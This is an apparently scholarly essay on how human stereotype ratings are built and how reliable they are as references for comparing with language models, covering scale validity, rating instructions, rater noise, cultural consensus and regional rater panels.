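A scale can be reliable and still have the wrong dimensions. Suppose a warmth scale has two words about sociability and two about morality, which *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* also treats as separate parts of warmth. If the ratings correlate at 0.8 within each pair and 0.5 across pairs, the usual formula gives a high reliability of 0.86. But the scale combines both parts in one score, so a group that people see as friendly and dishonest gets the same middling score as a group about which they have no strong opinion.

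Measurement invariance is the condition that the scale works the same way for every group. It has three levels, which build on each other. For nurses and bankers they would mean the following:

- **Configural:** "competitive" belongs with the competence words for both groups.
- **Metric:** the word also has the same weight for both, so one more point of perceived competence raises the "competitive" rating by the same amount.
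- **Scalar:** the starting points are equal too, so respondents who see nurses and bankers as equally competent also rate them as equally competitive.

Comparing averages requires the scalar level. Suppose respondents see nurses and bankers as equally competent and give nurses 3.5 on all five words. They give bankers 3.5 on four words but 4.5 on "competitive", because the word also makes them think of rivalry. The bankers' average is 3.7, so they appear more competent by 0.2 points. This equals the gap in competence between bisexual people and women in Ostrow and Lopez's survey.

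The metric level is enough for some other questions, such as whether warmth predicts pity equally well for two groups, because adding a constant to all of a group's ratings doesn't change a correlation across its raters. But researchers who compare a survey with a model compute a correlation across groups, which can change if the constant differs between groups.

### How often the scales pass

In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) collected the raw data from 66 publications and ran these tests on all of it. They counted each group or other target once for each dataset it appeared in.

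| | English-language studies | German studies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 | 107 |
| Participants | 20,819 | 10,854 | 31,673 |
| Targets rated | 586 | 507 | 1,093 |
| Expected two dimensions fit | 204 | 178 | 382 (35%) |
| Tested for invariance | 189 | 160 | 349 (32%) |
| Reached the scalar level | 67 | 58 | 125 (11%) |

Average reliability was good, at 0.81 to 0.85 for the two dimensions across the two sets of studies, but the expected dimensions fitted only about a third of the targets. The last row includes partial invariance, which lets some starting points differ as long as at least two words per dimension work the same way for all targets. Friehs and colleagues conclude that comparisons of averages were potentially biased in about eight in nine cases.

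Most of the 1,093 targets were never tested for equal intercepts because the warmth and competence dimensions did not fit their ratings. Of the 349 that were tested, 36% reached the scalar level. Results also varied widely between datasets. All ten targets were fully comparable in one dataset, but in another with 204 targets, the dimensions fitted 50 and only five were comparable.

The tests may also have been too strict for some of the data. Many of the samples were small for this kind of analysis, and the method treated one person's ratings of different targets as if they came from different people. Friehs and colleagues note that newer methods tolerate small deviations better. The rated targets included companies, faces, animals and geometrical forms, so the 11% isn't specific to surveys of social groups. Friehs and colleagues obtained data from 36% of the eligible English-language studies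 and 72% of the German ones.

A poor fit is also weaker evidence against using the group averages as a reference standard than it seems. Factor analysis looks at how respondents differ from each other when they rate one group, while a comparison with a language model uses the differences between the groups' averages. Under a societal instruction, all respondents are trying to report the same thing, so much of the variation between them could come from error and from habits in using the scale. For example, someone who rates everything highly raises warmth and competence together, which can blur the two dimensions within a group even if the averages separate them clearly, as they do for elderly people.

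Unequal starting points are a more direct threat, because they shift the averages and surveying more people doesn't remove them. They matter more when the groups' true averages are close together. For example, they might move each group's average up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a perfect measure would still correlate with the survey at 0.97. If that standard deviation is only 0.25, close to that of the ten occupations on assertiveness in Fraser's study, the correlation falls to 0.78. A survey whose groups range from homeless people to the middle class probably remains usable despite some failure of invariance, but one that compares similar groups may not.

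Friehs and colleagues can't explain why invariance fails so often. They suggest that respondents may find some targets harder to rate than others, and recommend interviewing people about how they understand the questions.

Differences between countries can cause the same problem. In *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model*, Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues analysed ratings of heads of state, physicians and protesters against COVID measures by 2,901 people in eight countries. Warmth worked in much the same way across countries, but competence was more specific to each culture. This complicates surveys such as Ostrow and Lopez's, whose respondents could live in any country.

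### Where the words came from

Halkias and Diamantopoulos (2020), in *Universal Dimensions of Individuals' Perception*, attribute the scales' problems to how Fiske and colleagues built them. In their first study, published in 1999, 42 students rated 17 groups on 27 adjectives, or 459 ratings each. The researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each group and kept ten adjectives that gave the expected results for most groups. Even under lenient guidelines, a factor analysis needs at least 100 people, or five per adjective, but this study had about 1.6 per adjective. Respondents in the 2002 study had to give even more ratings, 598 each.

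The original researchers also calculated reliability from the 17 group averages, as if each group were a respondent. Halkias and Diamantopoulos object that this can hide the fact that a scale works badly for a particular group. The objection is fair, but the consistency of the group averages is also relevant to someone who only wants to rank groups.

The words then changed from study to study. "Likeable" disappeared between 1999 and 2002 without explanation. A later part of the 2002 article added "friendly", "well-intentioned" and "trustworthy" to the warmth scale and removed "tolerant". On the competence scale, it replaced "competitive" and "independent" with "capable", "efficient" and "skillful". Two papers that both report "competence" may therefore be based on ratings of different traits.

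To find better words, Halkias and Diamantopoulos started with 35 adjectives from the earlier studies and put them through four tests:

- Three linguists judged whether each word was ambiguous.
- Fifteen people sorted the words into groups of their own choosing.
- Another 28 people received the definitions of warmth and competence and assigned each word to one of them or to neither.
- Finally, 136 people saw a pair of countries, such as Spain and Sweden, and decided which of the two each word described better.

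Eleven words passed all four: friendly, kind, likable, nice and warm for warmth, and capable, competent, efficient, skillful, industrious and intelligent for competence. Only "warm", "competent" and "intelligent" were also among the nine words in the main 2002 scale.

All the linguists called "competitive" ambiguous, since it can mean highly qualified or eager to beat others. Yet 23 of the 28 people in the third test assigned it to competence, as Fiske and colleagues had intended. The ambiguity may therefore cause few problems when people consider the word by itself, but it could cause more when they rate a particular group, because the group's name may suggest one meaning or the other, as in the example of the bankers.

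None of the five new warmth words is about honesty or trust. "Trustworthy" did not qualify because only 12 of the 28 people assigned it to warmth, while eight chose competence and eight chose neither. But warmth is supposed to measure a group's perceived intentions, and whether the group seems trustworthy is central to that. A scale of "friendly", "kind" and "nice" is more uniform partly because it covers less, so a group seen as friendly but dishonest could score well on it.

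Halkias and Diamantopoulos then tested the remaining words on larger samples. Friehs and colleagues list the result as one of the few cases of full scalar invariance, but that test compared respondents from two countries rating the same targets, so it didn't establish that the words work the same way for different social groups. Friehs and colleagues also describe the scale as a German one, so the English words would need a separate test.

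Ostrow and Lopez's results barely changed when they used only the better-validated words. This suggests that the order of their seven groups, and the models' agreement with it, doesn't depend on a few ambiguous adjectives. However, it doesn't show whether the scale is invariant, because if respondents apply a different standard of competence to women than to men, the ratings for every word on the scale will shift, including "competent" itself.

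### Society's view or one's own?

Average ratings also depend on whose view the question asks for. *‘Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not’* (Kotzur, Veit and colleagues, 2020) compared asking participants how society sees a group with asking for their own view, in three experiments with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants. Asking for society's view produced more negative ratings, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. For example, a group seen as warm and incompetent would get a lower competence rating when participants were asked for society's view, but about the same warmth rating.

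The effect differs between groups and dimensions, so researchers can't convert one kind of rating into the other by adding a constant. Kotzur and colleagues compared the two instructions only for targets where the scale worked the same way under both. In their review, Friehs and colleagues count 11 such targets out of 37.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Internal Motivation to Control Prejudice Mediates Stereotype Knowledge-to-Endorsement Link*, Kurdi gave each of 399 Americans one of the two instructions and had them rate homeless people, professionals, elderly people, the middle class and African Americans.

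| Instruction | Average warmth | Standard deviation | Average competence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 3.27 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 1.18 |
| Personal | 3.46 | 0.77 | 3.42 | 0.86 |

The personal ratings were higher, by an amount that depended on the group, and varied less. The standard deviations cover all ratings of all five groups, so they combine differences between groups with disagreement between respondents. Under the societal instruction, disagreement alone accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.74 in warmth. If respondents disagreed about as much when giving their own views, the groups' average warmth ratings must have been very close.

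In *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,269 ethnic Slovaks who matched the population in age, gender, education and region. Each person rated either Roma or Hungarians under one of the two instructions, so having just rated another group couldn't influence the ratings. On a combined measure of warmth and competence, ratings were lower under the societal instruction than under the personal one, by 0.56 for Roma and 0.20 for Hungarians. Only the drop for Roma was significant, but the two drops didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the instruction matters more for a stigmatised group. Roma scored 1.9 below Hungarians under the societal instruction and 1.5 below them under the personal one.

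In this experiment, scalar invariance between the instructions failed, and Findor and colleagues warn against comparing the averages directly. But their test also covered emotions and intended behaviour, so the failure may have come from those scales rather than from warmth and competence.

Kotzur and colleagues propose asking respondents for their own views and averaging them, instead of asking each person to estimate what society thinks. One argument for this is that people know their own opinion better. In a small Slovak interview study that Findor and colleagues cite, participants found it easier to answer for themselves than for the majority. People also tend to overestimate how widely others accept prejudice. If everyone privately rates a group's warmth at 3.5 but thinks most people would say 2.5, the societal instruction yields an average of 2.5 even though nobody holds that view.

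The argument for the societal instruction is that people may not report their own views honestly. Politeness probably distorts warmth ratings more than competence ratings, since calling a group warm is an easy way to sound kind. In experiments with French students, those who believed a test could expose their real attitudes rated elderly and disabled people as much less warm than other students did, but only slightly less competent. The difference in warmth was greatest among students who avoid prejudice mainly because of what others might think. The students who believed in the test may have guessed that the researchers expected harsher answers, although that wouldn't easily explain why competence ratings changed so little.

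Kurdi's second study suggests that politeness is only part of the explanation. Respondents endorsed stereotypes less if they said that avoiding prejudice was personally important to them, while concern about other people's reactions had no such effect. Many people may therefore give kinder personal ratings because they really reject the stereotype. Kurdi notes that people may also answer questions about their motives in a way that makes them look good.

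Findor and colleagues recommend treating the two kinds of rating as potentially separate constructs, which seems the best solution for research on language models too. A personal average is the better reference for claims about what people believe, while a societal average is better for claims about a group's reputation, even an exaggerated one. Such reputations are common in text. The 2.5 in the example above isn't simply a mistake if writers share a false impression of what everyone thinks and write accordingly.

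Researchers should choose which ratings to use before they see the model's scores. The societal ratings in Kurdi's study are more spread out, so a measure could correlate better with them without being any better at detecting stereotypes. For a chat model, the prompt should also use the same instruction as the survey. Otherwise, even a model that answers perfectly would give ratings that differ from people's, most of all for the groups with the worst reputations.

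### How rater noise limits the correlation

Even if the words, the scale and the instruction are all sound, the average rating would still contain random error because a limited number of people rated each group. This error limits how closely any measure can be expected to agree with the average.

Let T be the variance of the groups' true averages, and E the variance of a single respondent's error. The reliability of one respondent's ratings is

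ρ = T / (T + E)

Averaging over k respondents with independent errors divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

T / (T + E/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Friehs and colleagues' re-analysis concerns a different kind of reliability, which is how closely the ratings for the words on a scale agree with each other. A respondent can give a group the same rating on four words for warmth and still disagree with everyone else.

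With 15 raters, as in Joseph and Morgan's survey, and an illustrative single-rater reliability of 0.2, the average rating has a reliability of 3/3.8, or 0.79. A measure that reproduced the true averages exactly would have an expected correlation with the observed averages of about 0.89, the square root of that reliability. A measure that correlates with the true averages at 0.6 would have an expected correlation with the observed averages of about 0.53.

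The table gives this ceiling for the numbers of raters in several of the surveys that researchers have compared with models.

| Raters per group | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Cao's pilot) | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 15 (Joseph and Morgan) | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 20 (Cao's main survey) | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 57 (the ratings Fraser used) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 97 (Ostrow and Lopez) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

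All three columns are realistic. The averages and standard deviations that Kurdi reports for the societal instruction imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.5 for warmth and 0.7 for competence. These values are high because the five groups came from different corners of the stereotype content model. For the ten occupations in Fraser's study, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, single-rater reliability is about 0.45 for morality but only 0.05 for assertiveness, because the occupations hardly differ in assertiveness. The number of raters a survey needs therefore depends on how similar the groups are. Twenty raters are more than enough to distinguish homeless people from professionals, but far too few to rank occupations by assertiveness.

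Dividing each correlation by its ceiling can change which result looks better. Suppose a measure correlates with a survey at 0.6 on one scale and 0.5 on another, with 15 raters for each. If the single-rater reliability is 0.5 on the first scale and 0.05 on the second, the measure reaches 62% of the ceiling on the first and 75% on the second. It probably captures the second scale better, despite the lower correlation. Differences in reliability could explain part of the difference that Joseph and Morgan found between scales, and they could check this by calculating each scale's reliability from the individual ratings.

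Noise doesn't explain every low correlation, however. With 57 raters, the ceiling for assertiveness is still about 0.87, well above the correlation of 0.53 for the respondents' own words. The disagreement over farmers explains that low correlation much better than noise does. The ceiling is also an expected value for Pearson's coefficient, so with only seven or ten groups, a measure can exceed it by chance.

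Researchers can estimate reliability without assuming a value for ρ by comparing two halves of the raters, as Ayesh and colleagues did for social media posts. If the halves' averages correlate at 0.6, the formula with k = 2 gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average across all raters and a ceiling of 0.87.

This calculation detects only errors that differ between raters. If most respondents add half a point to their warmth ratings of disabled people out of politeness, the two halves will agree on the inflated rating, and the estimated ceiling will be as high as if everyone had been candid. A chat model trained to be polite might add the same half point, which would bring its ratings closer to the survey's but further from what people think.

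## Who answers: region, group membership and shared belief

Joseph and Morgan collected no demographic data because they assumed that any American can report what Americans believe. Any study that averages a few dozen answers and treats the result as society's view makes a similar assumption. The assumption may hold for some stereotypes but not others. Researchers can test it with a method that anthropologists developed in the 1980s for a different purpose.

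### Working out a shared answer from agreement

An anthropologist who asks people about plants, diseases or kinship often gets conflicting answers and has no answer key to check them against. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* how to estimate the key, and each person's knowledge of it, from the answers alone. Tennis players agree on questions about tennis because they know the game, while people who don't know it guess and give different answers. Someone who often agrees with everybody else therefore probably knows a lot.

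Cultural consensus theory assumes that the same correct answers apply to everyone and that people answer independently. It also assumes that each person has a fixed probability D of knowing the answer to any question, which Romney and colleagues call cultural competence. A person who doesn't know the answer picks one of the L options at random, so they answer correctly with probability D + (1 − D)/L. With five options and a competence of 0.7, that probability is 0.76.

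Two people, A and B, give the same answer if both know it or if they match by luck:

P(A and B match) = D_A × D_B + (1 − D_A × D_B)/L

Researchers can count how often two people give the same answer and solve for the product of their competences. Three people give three products, which is enough to find each person's competence. If A and B agree on 77% of a long list of true–false questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 65%, the products are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Only competences of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C fit all three.

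These competences then determine how much each answer counts. A is right 95% of the time, B 80% and C 75%. If A says "true" while B and C say "false", the chance that A is right and the others wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475, compared with 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03 for the reverse. "True" is therefore the better guess, with a probability of 61%, although a majority vote would pick "false". Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four people when the subject is familiar.

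The method can also test whether there is a single answer key. If there is, any two people's answers should correlate positively, apart from chance. Negative correlations mean that people don't share the same knowledge, or that something else has gone wrong. Researchers run a factor analysis on the people instead of the questions and look for one dominant factor, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least three times as large as the next.

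This test can miss a moderate disagreement. Suppose there are two equally large camps, each with its own answer key, and everyone has a competence of 0.8. On true–false questions, two people from the same camp match 82% of the time. If the keys differ on half of the questions, people from different camps match 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and the analysis yields two equally strong factors. But if the keys differ on a quarter of the questions, people from different camps match 66% of the time and the first factor is three times as large as the second, which is just enough for the data to pass as one culture.

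A survey with a societal instruction suits this approach in principle, since all respondents are trying to report the same thing. The formal model handles only categorical answers, but *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide to the method, describes an informal version that makes fewer assumptions and works with ratings. That version still requires people to have rated the same items. In Joseph and Morgan's survey, each person rated four random identities out of 57, so about three in four pairs of respondents had no identity in common.

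The assumption that each respondent has a fixed competence is also doubtful for stereotypes. A person may know exactly what people say about their own region but very little about what they say elsewhere. The method also treats a minority of respondents who know a different set of stereotypes as poorly informed and gives them less weight. That makes sense if they are wrong about society's view, but not if "society" means something different to them.

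### People agree less about warmth

Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, measured agreement about groups more directly, in eight studies with 2,356 people. The team included proponents of the agency–beliefs–communion model and proponents of the stereotype content model, who had disagreed about whether people spontaneously use warmth to tell groups apart. The first four studies provide the comparison across four continents, with 715 participants in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

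Participants rated dozens of groups from their own country on one dimension, then rated them all again, which allowed the researchers to separate lasting personal opinions from random inconsistency. A difference is shared when raters generally agree on it, such as putting celebrities above homeless people on agency. It is personal when, for example, one rater puts academics above white-collar workers both times and another does the reverse. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings that comes from shared differences, then the percentage from personal differences. The rest comes from error and from some people giving higher ratings in general.

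| Country | Raters | Agency | Beliefs | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 201 | 55 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 16 / 47 |
| Germany | 142 | 55 / 31 | 54 / 26 | 17 / 42 |
| Tamil Nadu | 180 | 36 / 37 | 13 / 43 | 6 / 55 |
| South Africa | 192 | 30 / 35 | 31 / 35 | 10 / 48 |
| All four | 715 | 45 / 32 | 37 / 36 | 12 / 48 |

In every country, people agreed much more about which groups have status and power than about which are warm. The result for beliefs is less general. In Tamil Nadu, where most of the groups were castes, people agreed little about which were conservative.

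These percentages affect how many raters a survey needs. If each person rates only a few groups, the shared percentage is the reliability of a single rater. By the formula for averages in the previous section, 20 raters give a reliability of 0.94 for agency but only 0.73 for warmth. It would take about 120 raters to measure warmth as reliably as 20 measure agency. Warmth is one of the two dimensions that researchers most often compare with language models, so many of these comparisons rely on the less reliable ratings.

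Adding raters makes an average more precise, but if warmth ratings depend on who the raters are, a large sample of the wrong people still gives the wrong average. Koch and colleagues found that people see groups as warmer when the groups resemble them. In their fifth study, 291 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated 42 groups and themselves. Estimated warmth was 3.2 out of 10 for groups at the opposite end of the beliefs scale from the rater and 5.7 for groups at the same point. For agency, the estimates were 3.9 and 5.0.

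The sixth study tested whether similarity causes the higher warmth ratings. Some of its 961 participants named four groups they didn't belong to, ranging from very traditional to very modern, and then rated each group's warmth. The effect of similarity was even larger here, with estimates from 2.4 to 7.2. But the participants chose the groups themselves, and a progressive person asked for a very traditional group may well think of one they already dislike. There was also an effect in the opposite direction. When people began by naming trustworthy and untrustworthy groups, they saw the trustworthy ones as more similar to themselves, so similarity and warmth probably influence each other.

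A rough calculation shows how much the choice of sample could matter. Participants in the fifth and seventh studies, all recruited on Mechanical Turk, rated their own beliefs at 54 and 71 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means more progressive. If everyone places a group at the conservative end of this scale, the effect found in the fifth study implies that the seventh study's sample would rate that group about 0.4 points less warm out of 10 than the fifth study's sample would. It would rate a group at the progressive end about 0.4 points warmer, so the gap between the two groups would shift by about 0.8 points even if nobody changed their opinion. Weighting by sex, education and race, as Kozlowski's team did, wouldn't necessarily correct this, because people in the same demographic category can have very different politics.

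Disagreement about warmth also helps to settle the dispute between the two models. In the last two studies, 389 people arranged 30 groups on a screen by similarity and then rated them. The averaged arrangements closely reflected agency and beliefs (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97) but reflected warmth much less well (0.59 and 0.39). When the researchers analysed each person separately, warmth correlated with the arrangements nearly as strongly as the other two did, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.53. People use warmth to distinguish groups but disagree about which groups are warm, so averaging hides much of its effect.

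The fifth study, at least, asked raters what they themselves thought. People might agree more about a group's reputation for warmth than about whether they find it warm, so these results apply most directly to surveys that also ask for raters' own views.

### Living in the region or abroad

Stereotypes can also differ between places. For *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) had three language models produce about 81,000 pairs of a nationality or regional identity and an attribute, starting from examples in earlier collections. They selected the most distinctive pairs, about 1,000 for each of eight world regions, and asked raters whether each pair was a stereotype in society, regardless of whether they agreed with it. Raters could also answer "unsure".

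Three people living in the region judged each pair. For every region except North America, three people who identified with the region but lived in North America then judged the pairs too. At least one regional rater recognised 7,750 of the pairs as stereotypes, but all three recognised only 1,171 of them. For some of the pairs, the table shows how many of the three raters in each panel recognised the stereotype.

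| Association | Living in the region | Living in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Italians: gangsters | 3 | 3 |
| Irish: violent | 3 | 2 |
| Japanese: greedy | 2 | 0 |
| Colombians: poor | 1 | 3 |
| Nepalese: mountaineers | 0 | 2 |
| Sri Lankans: good at cricket | 0 | 3 |

Jha and colleagues count a pair as a stereotype in a panel if at least two of its three members recognise it. By this rule, at least 10% of the stereotypes in each region were known only to the North American panel, and at least 10% to both panels. They conclude that stereotypes about the same groups vary considerably with where people live.

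That is plausible, but panels of three would often disagree even if region made no difference. Suppose that 70% of people know each stereotype, both in the region and in North America. Two random panels of three would disagree on about a third of the pairs. Of the pairs that at least one panel counted as a stereotype, 18% would appear to be known only in North America. A figure of "at least 10%" therefore doesn't establish a regional difference. The team published every rater's answers, so others can check whether people disagree more between panels than within them.

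"In the region" is also a broad category. The 89 raters lived in 16 countries. Those in South Asia all lived in India, so the regional panel that didn't recognise the stereotype about Sri Lankans and cricket included no one living in Sri Lanka. Those in East and South-East Asia lived in Indonesia, Vietnam or China, so "Japanese: greedy" may be what people in neighbouring countries say about the Japanese. The only raters in sub-Saharan Africa were three people in Kenya, who must have judged every pair for the region, including those about Nigerians and South Africans.

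The comparison is therefore between people who live in a region and people who identify with it but live elsewhere, and neither panel necessarily includes members of the stereotyped group. The two panels may also have had different societies in mind. Someone in California who recognises a stereotype of Colombians and someone in Brazil who doesn't could both be right about what the people around them believe.

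It is also unclear who rated how offensive the attributes are, because the main text places these raters in North America and the appendix places them in India. Anyone using the scores to compare how offensive different countries' stereotypes are would need to know which is correct.

### Stereotypes of one's own country

A more recent dataset records whether raters share the nationality they are judging. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, collected 4,789 associations in Spanish and English from 83 volunteers in 15 countries. The volunteers took part either in the same room at a workshop for language technology researchers and newcomers, or in an online hackathon. They were probably more educated than their countries' populations, and 92% said they could read and write English.

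Each volunteer saw a nationality with an attribute, such as Brazilians with "make strangers feel like family", and rated the statement "This is a known association in my region" from 1 to 5. They could then add another attribute for the nationality or another nationality for the attribute. The software showed these additions to later volunteers and favoured pairs about their own or nearby countries. The researchers then labelled the attributes as positive, neutral or negative and compared the average ratings:

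| Attribute | Own nationality | Other nationalities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.27 | 3.53 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | 4.20 | 3.57 | 0.63 |
| Negative | 3.51 | 3.43 | 0.08 |

Ivetta and colleagues call this pattern in-group leniency. People were less willing to say that a negative association with their own country was well known, while their ratings of other countries hardly depended on whether the attribute was positive or negative. The researchers suggest that people want to protect their group's image or give socially acceptable answers.

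However, volunteers rated negative stereotypes of their own country about as well known as those of other countries (averages of 3.51 and 3.43), while they rated other attributes 0.6 to 0.7 points higher for their own country. People may know more about their own country, which would raise all their ratings of it, and reluctance could then lower the negative ones again. Or the negative associations in the dataset may really have been less well known.

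The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the averages for one's own country and for other countries come from different sets of pairs. Volunteers rated only about a quarter of the pairs more than once, and the researchers report no significance test for the averages. Among pairs with at least two ratings, negative traits were nearly three times as common in the fifth that raters disagreed on most as in the rest. A better test would be to have people from Chile and Argentina rate the same traits for both countries.

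Volunteers rated positive attributes 0.76 points higher than negative ones for their own country, but only 0.10 points higher for other countries. If this pattern holds up, a polite chat model could agree better with ratings by group members than with ratings by outsiders, even if it were no better at reproducing the stereotypes that group members recognise.

### Collecting the associations first

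These studies all begin with a list of groups and attributes. StereoTales, by Le Jeune and colleagues, instead took associations from stories written by 23 language models, then asked people about them. The models wrote in ten languages, from Arabic to Ukrainian, with one characteristic of the main character fixed, such as a low income. Three smaller language models then extracted the character's other characteristics, including religion, education and occupation. StereoTales kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and appeared at least twice as often as chance would predict.

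The human raters were 247 UK residents from Prolific, with equal numbers of men and women and an average age of 43.5. About 90% were White. Each rated 50 associations, so each association got about eight ratings. Raters gave their own opinion on harm by answering "Do you think this association reinforces a harmful stereotype?" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They answered a separate question about whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data.

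The answers show why raters need to be asked separately whether a link is real and whether it is harmful. Raters mostly thought the link between non-binary people and the arts was both real and harmful, with an average harm rating of 3.88. They gave a similar harm rating (3.86) to the link between Jewish people and business, finance and law, but mostly thought it wasn't real. They considered the link between children and being students real and harmless (1.12). The answers about real-world data are still opinions, since the raters had no statistics to consult.

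The models answered the same questions, and their average harm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's. Le Jeune and colleagues also report that, on average, models and people agreed in 77% of cases on whether an association was harmful or benign. A model that called everything benign would agree with people 85% of the time, because people classified 666 of the 784 associations found across all languages as benign. None of the 23 models did better than that. The correlation is better evidence that the models' judgments of harm resemble people's.

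Models rated associations involving age, religion, income or immigration as slightly less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and associations involving gender as slightly more harmful, by 0.12. The researchers describe this as models underestimating some harms and overestimating others, but they acknowledge that the attributes affected probably depend on the panel. The gaps are so small that a younger or more diverse panel could easily reverse some of them.

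Individual ratings depend on the panel too. The link from living in a city to being childless got an average harm rating of 4.29, while the link from business, finance and law to being Jewish, an old antisemitic stereotype, got 3.71. With about eight raters each, the difference could be chance, or the mostly White British panel may have included few people who had experienced antisemitism. A panel with enough Jewish raters to report their ratings separately could show which explanation is right.

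Le Jeune and colleagues defend the single-country panel as a consistent reference point. They argue that raters from all over the world would disagree more and dilute the signal. But about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, and British raters may not recognise a stereotype specific to stories in Hindi or Arabic. The researchers accept this and treat their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds. The counts could still be too high, however, because raters elsewhere might find some of the associations harmless.

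The design makes it easy to add other panels because the associations come from the stories, not the raters. Researchers in India or Egypt could rate the same list without generating anything new.

### One average, a weighted average or several

Researchers who expect different kinds of people to give different answers have to decide how to combine them. Suppose that 10% of a population belong to a group and rate its warmth at 60 out of 100, while everyone else rates it at 40. In a survey where 30% of the respondents happen to be members, the options give different results:

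| Method | Result | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46 | The people who happened to take part |
| Average weighted to the population | 42 | The whole population, mostly non-members |
| Separate averages | 60 and 40 | Members and non-members |

A plain average is fine when different kinds of people agree, because who takes part then hardly matters. The American and German ratings of agency come fairly close to such agreement. The average for warmth depends much more on the sample, and it is difficult to say whose view it represents.

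Weighting corrects the proportions only for characteristics that the survey recorded, and it works only if the few respondents from an under-represented category resemble the rest of that category. It also reduces precision. Under 4% of Cao's sample were over 40, so weighting it by age would mean relying on a few older people. If half of the population is over 40 but only 4 of 100 respondents are, each of those four counts as 12.5 people, and the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average from 15 respondents.

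Even a perfectly weighted average mostly reflects the majority's view of a minority. That is appropriate for measuring what a typical member of the public thinks, but less useful for finding out which stereotypes a group's members encounter, because they may know of some that most other people have never heard.

Separate averages keep this information, but each needs enough raters. Three per panel, as in SeeGULL, is far too few for a graded rating. Researchers also have to decide how to group raters, and Koch's results suggest that for warmth, a rater's politics may matter as much as their ethnicity or nationality. If researchers try many groupings and report the one that best fits a model, they repeat the problem of choosing templates by their fit.

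A reasonable approach is to record who the respondents are, keep their individual answers, and check whether the main groups of raters agree before combining their ratings. If the groups agree, a single average is simpler and more precise. Otherwise, researchers can compare the model with each group separately and report the correlation between the groups' averages. A model that correlates at 0.6 with one group and 0.5 with another may be closer to the first, but if the two groups' averages correlate at 0.95, the difference could easily be noise.

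## What agreement between survey and model can show

The main comparisons of human ratings with models differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Question (instruction) | Respondents | Raters per group | Groups | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Five most typical adjectives (ambiguous) | 100 to 333 students per round | All | 1 | GPT2 to GPT3.5 | Average precision, 0.12 to 0.47 |
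| Kozlowski and colleagues | Slider, 0–100 (personal) | 398 | Up to 398 | 59 words, 11 of them occupations | Word embeddings | Pearson, 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Joseph and Morgan | Sliders (personal) | 247 | About 15 | 56 | Word embeddings | Pearson, average 0.32, including three older datasets |
| Cao and colleagues | Slider, 0–100 (societal) | 133 | 20 | 25 | BERT, RoBERTa | Kendall, 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Fraser and colleagues (2024) | Scale, 1–5 (societal) | 400 | About 57 | 10 | Four kinds of text, scored with RoBERTa | Spearman, from below 0 to above 0.5 |
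| Ostrow and Lopez | Scale, 1–5 (societal) | 97 | 97 | 7 | Three chat models | Spearman, 0.43 to 0.96 |

Two coefficients in the same row can be compared if they are for the same scale, because they then use the same ratings and groups. On gender, for example, the embedding trained on Google News matched the survey better than the one trained on books (0.88 against 0.76), and this difference must come from the embeddings.

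Coefficients from different rows mostly aren't comparable, even after conversion. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.21, so Joseph and Morgan's average result and Cao and colleagues' best result are nearly equal. But Joseph and Morgan's result averages over good and poor methods and compares identities on one scale at a time, while Cao and colleagues' is the best of eight and mixes comparisons between groups with comparisons between traits.

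The high figures in the last row come from only seven groups, too few to show that chat models match people better than embeddings did. Joseph and Morgan published their data, as did Cao and colleagues, so researchers could make a direct comparison without a new survey by scoring the same groups with a current model. However, that model may have learned from the published ratings.

### Three links in one number

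Even a precise correlation is hard to interpret, because it depends on three links:

- **a**, how closely the survey averages follow the stereotype that people share
- **b**, how closely the model's associations follow that stereotype
- **c**, how closely the measure's scores follow the model's associations

If each of these is a correlation and the errors at the three links are unrelated, the expected correlation between survey and scores is

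r = a × b × c

A good survey (0.9), a model that has learned the stereotype well (0.9) and a poor measure (0.4) give a correlation of 0.32. The correlation is the same if the 0.4 belongs to the survey or to the model's learning and the other two values are 0.9, so a researcher can't tell from the correlation alone which of the three is weak.

A high correlation is more informative, since none of the three factors can be greater than 1. If r is 0.88, all three must be at least 0.88. But this holds only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose a measure reflects only how favourably a text describes a group. People tend to call the groups they like warm, so the scores will correlate with warmth ratings even though the measure doesn't distinguish warmth from other good qualities.

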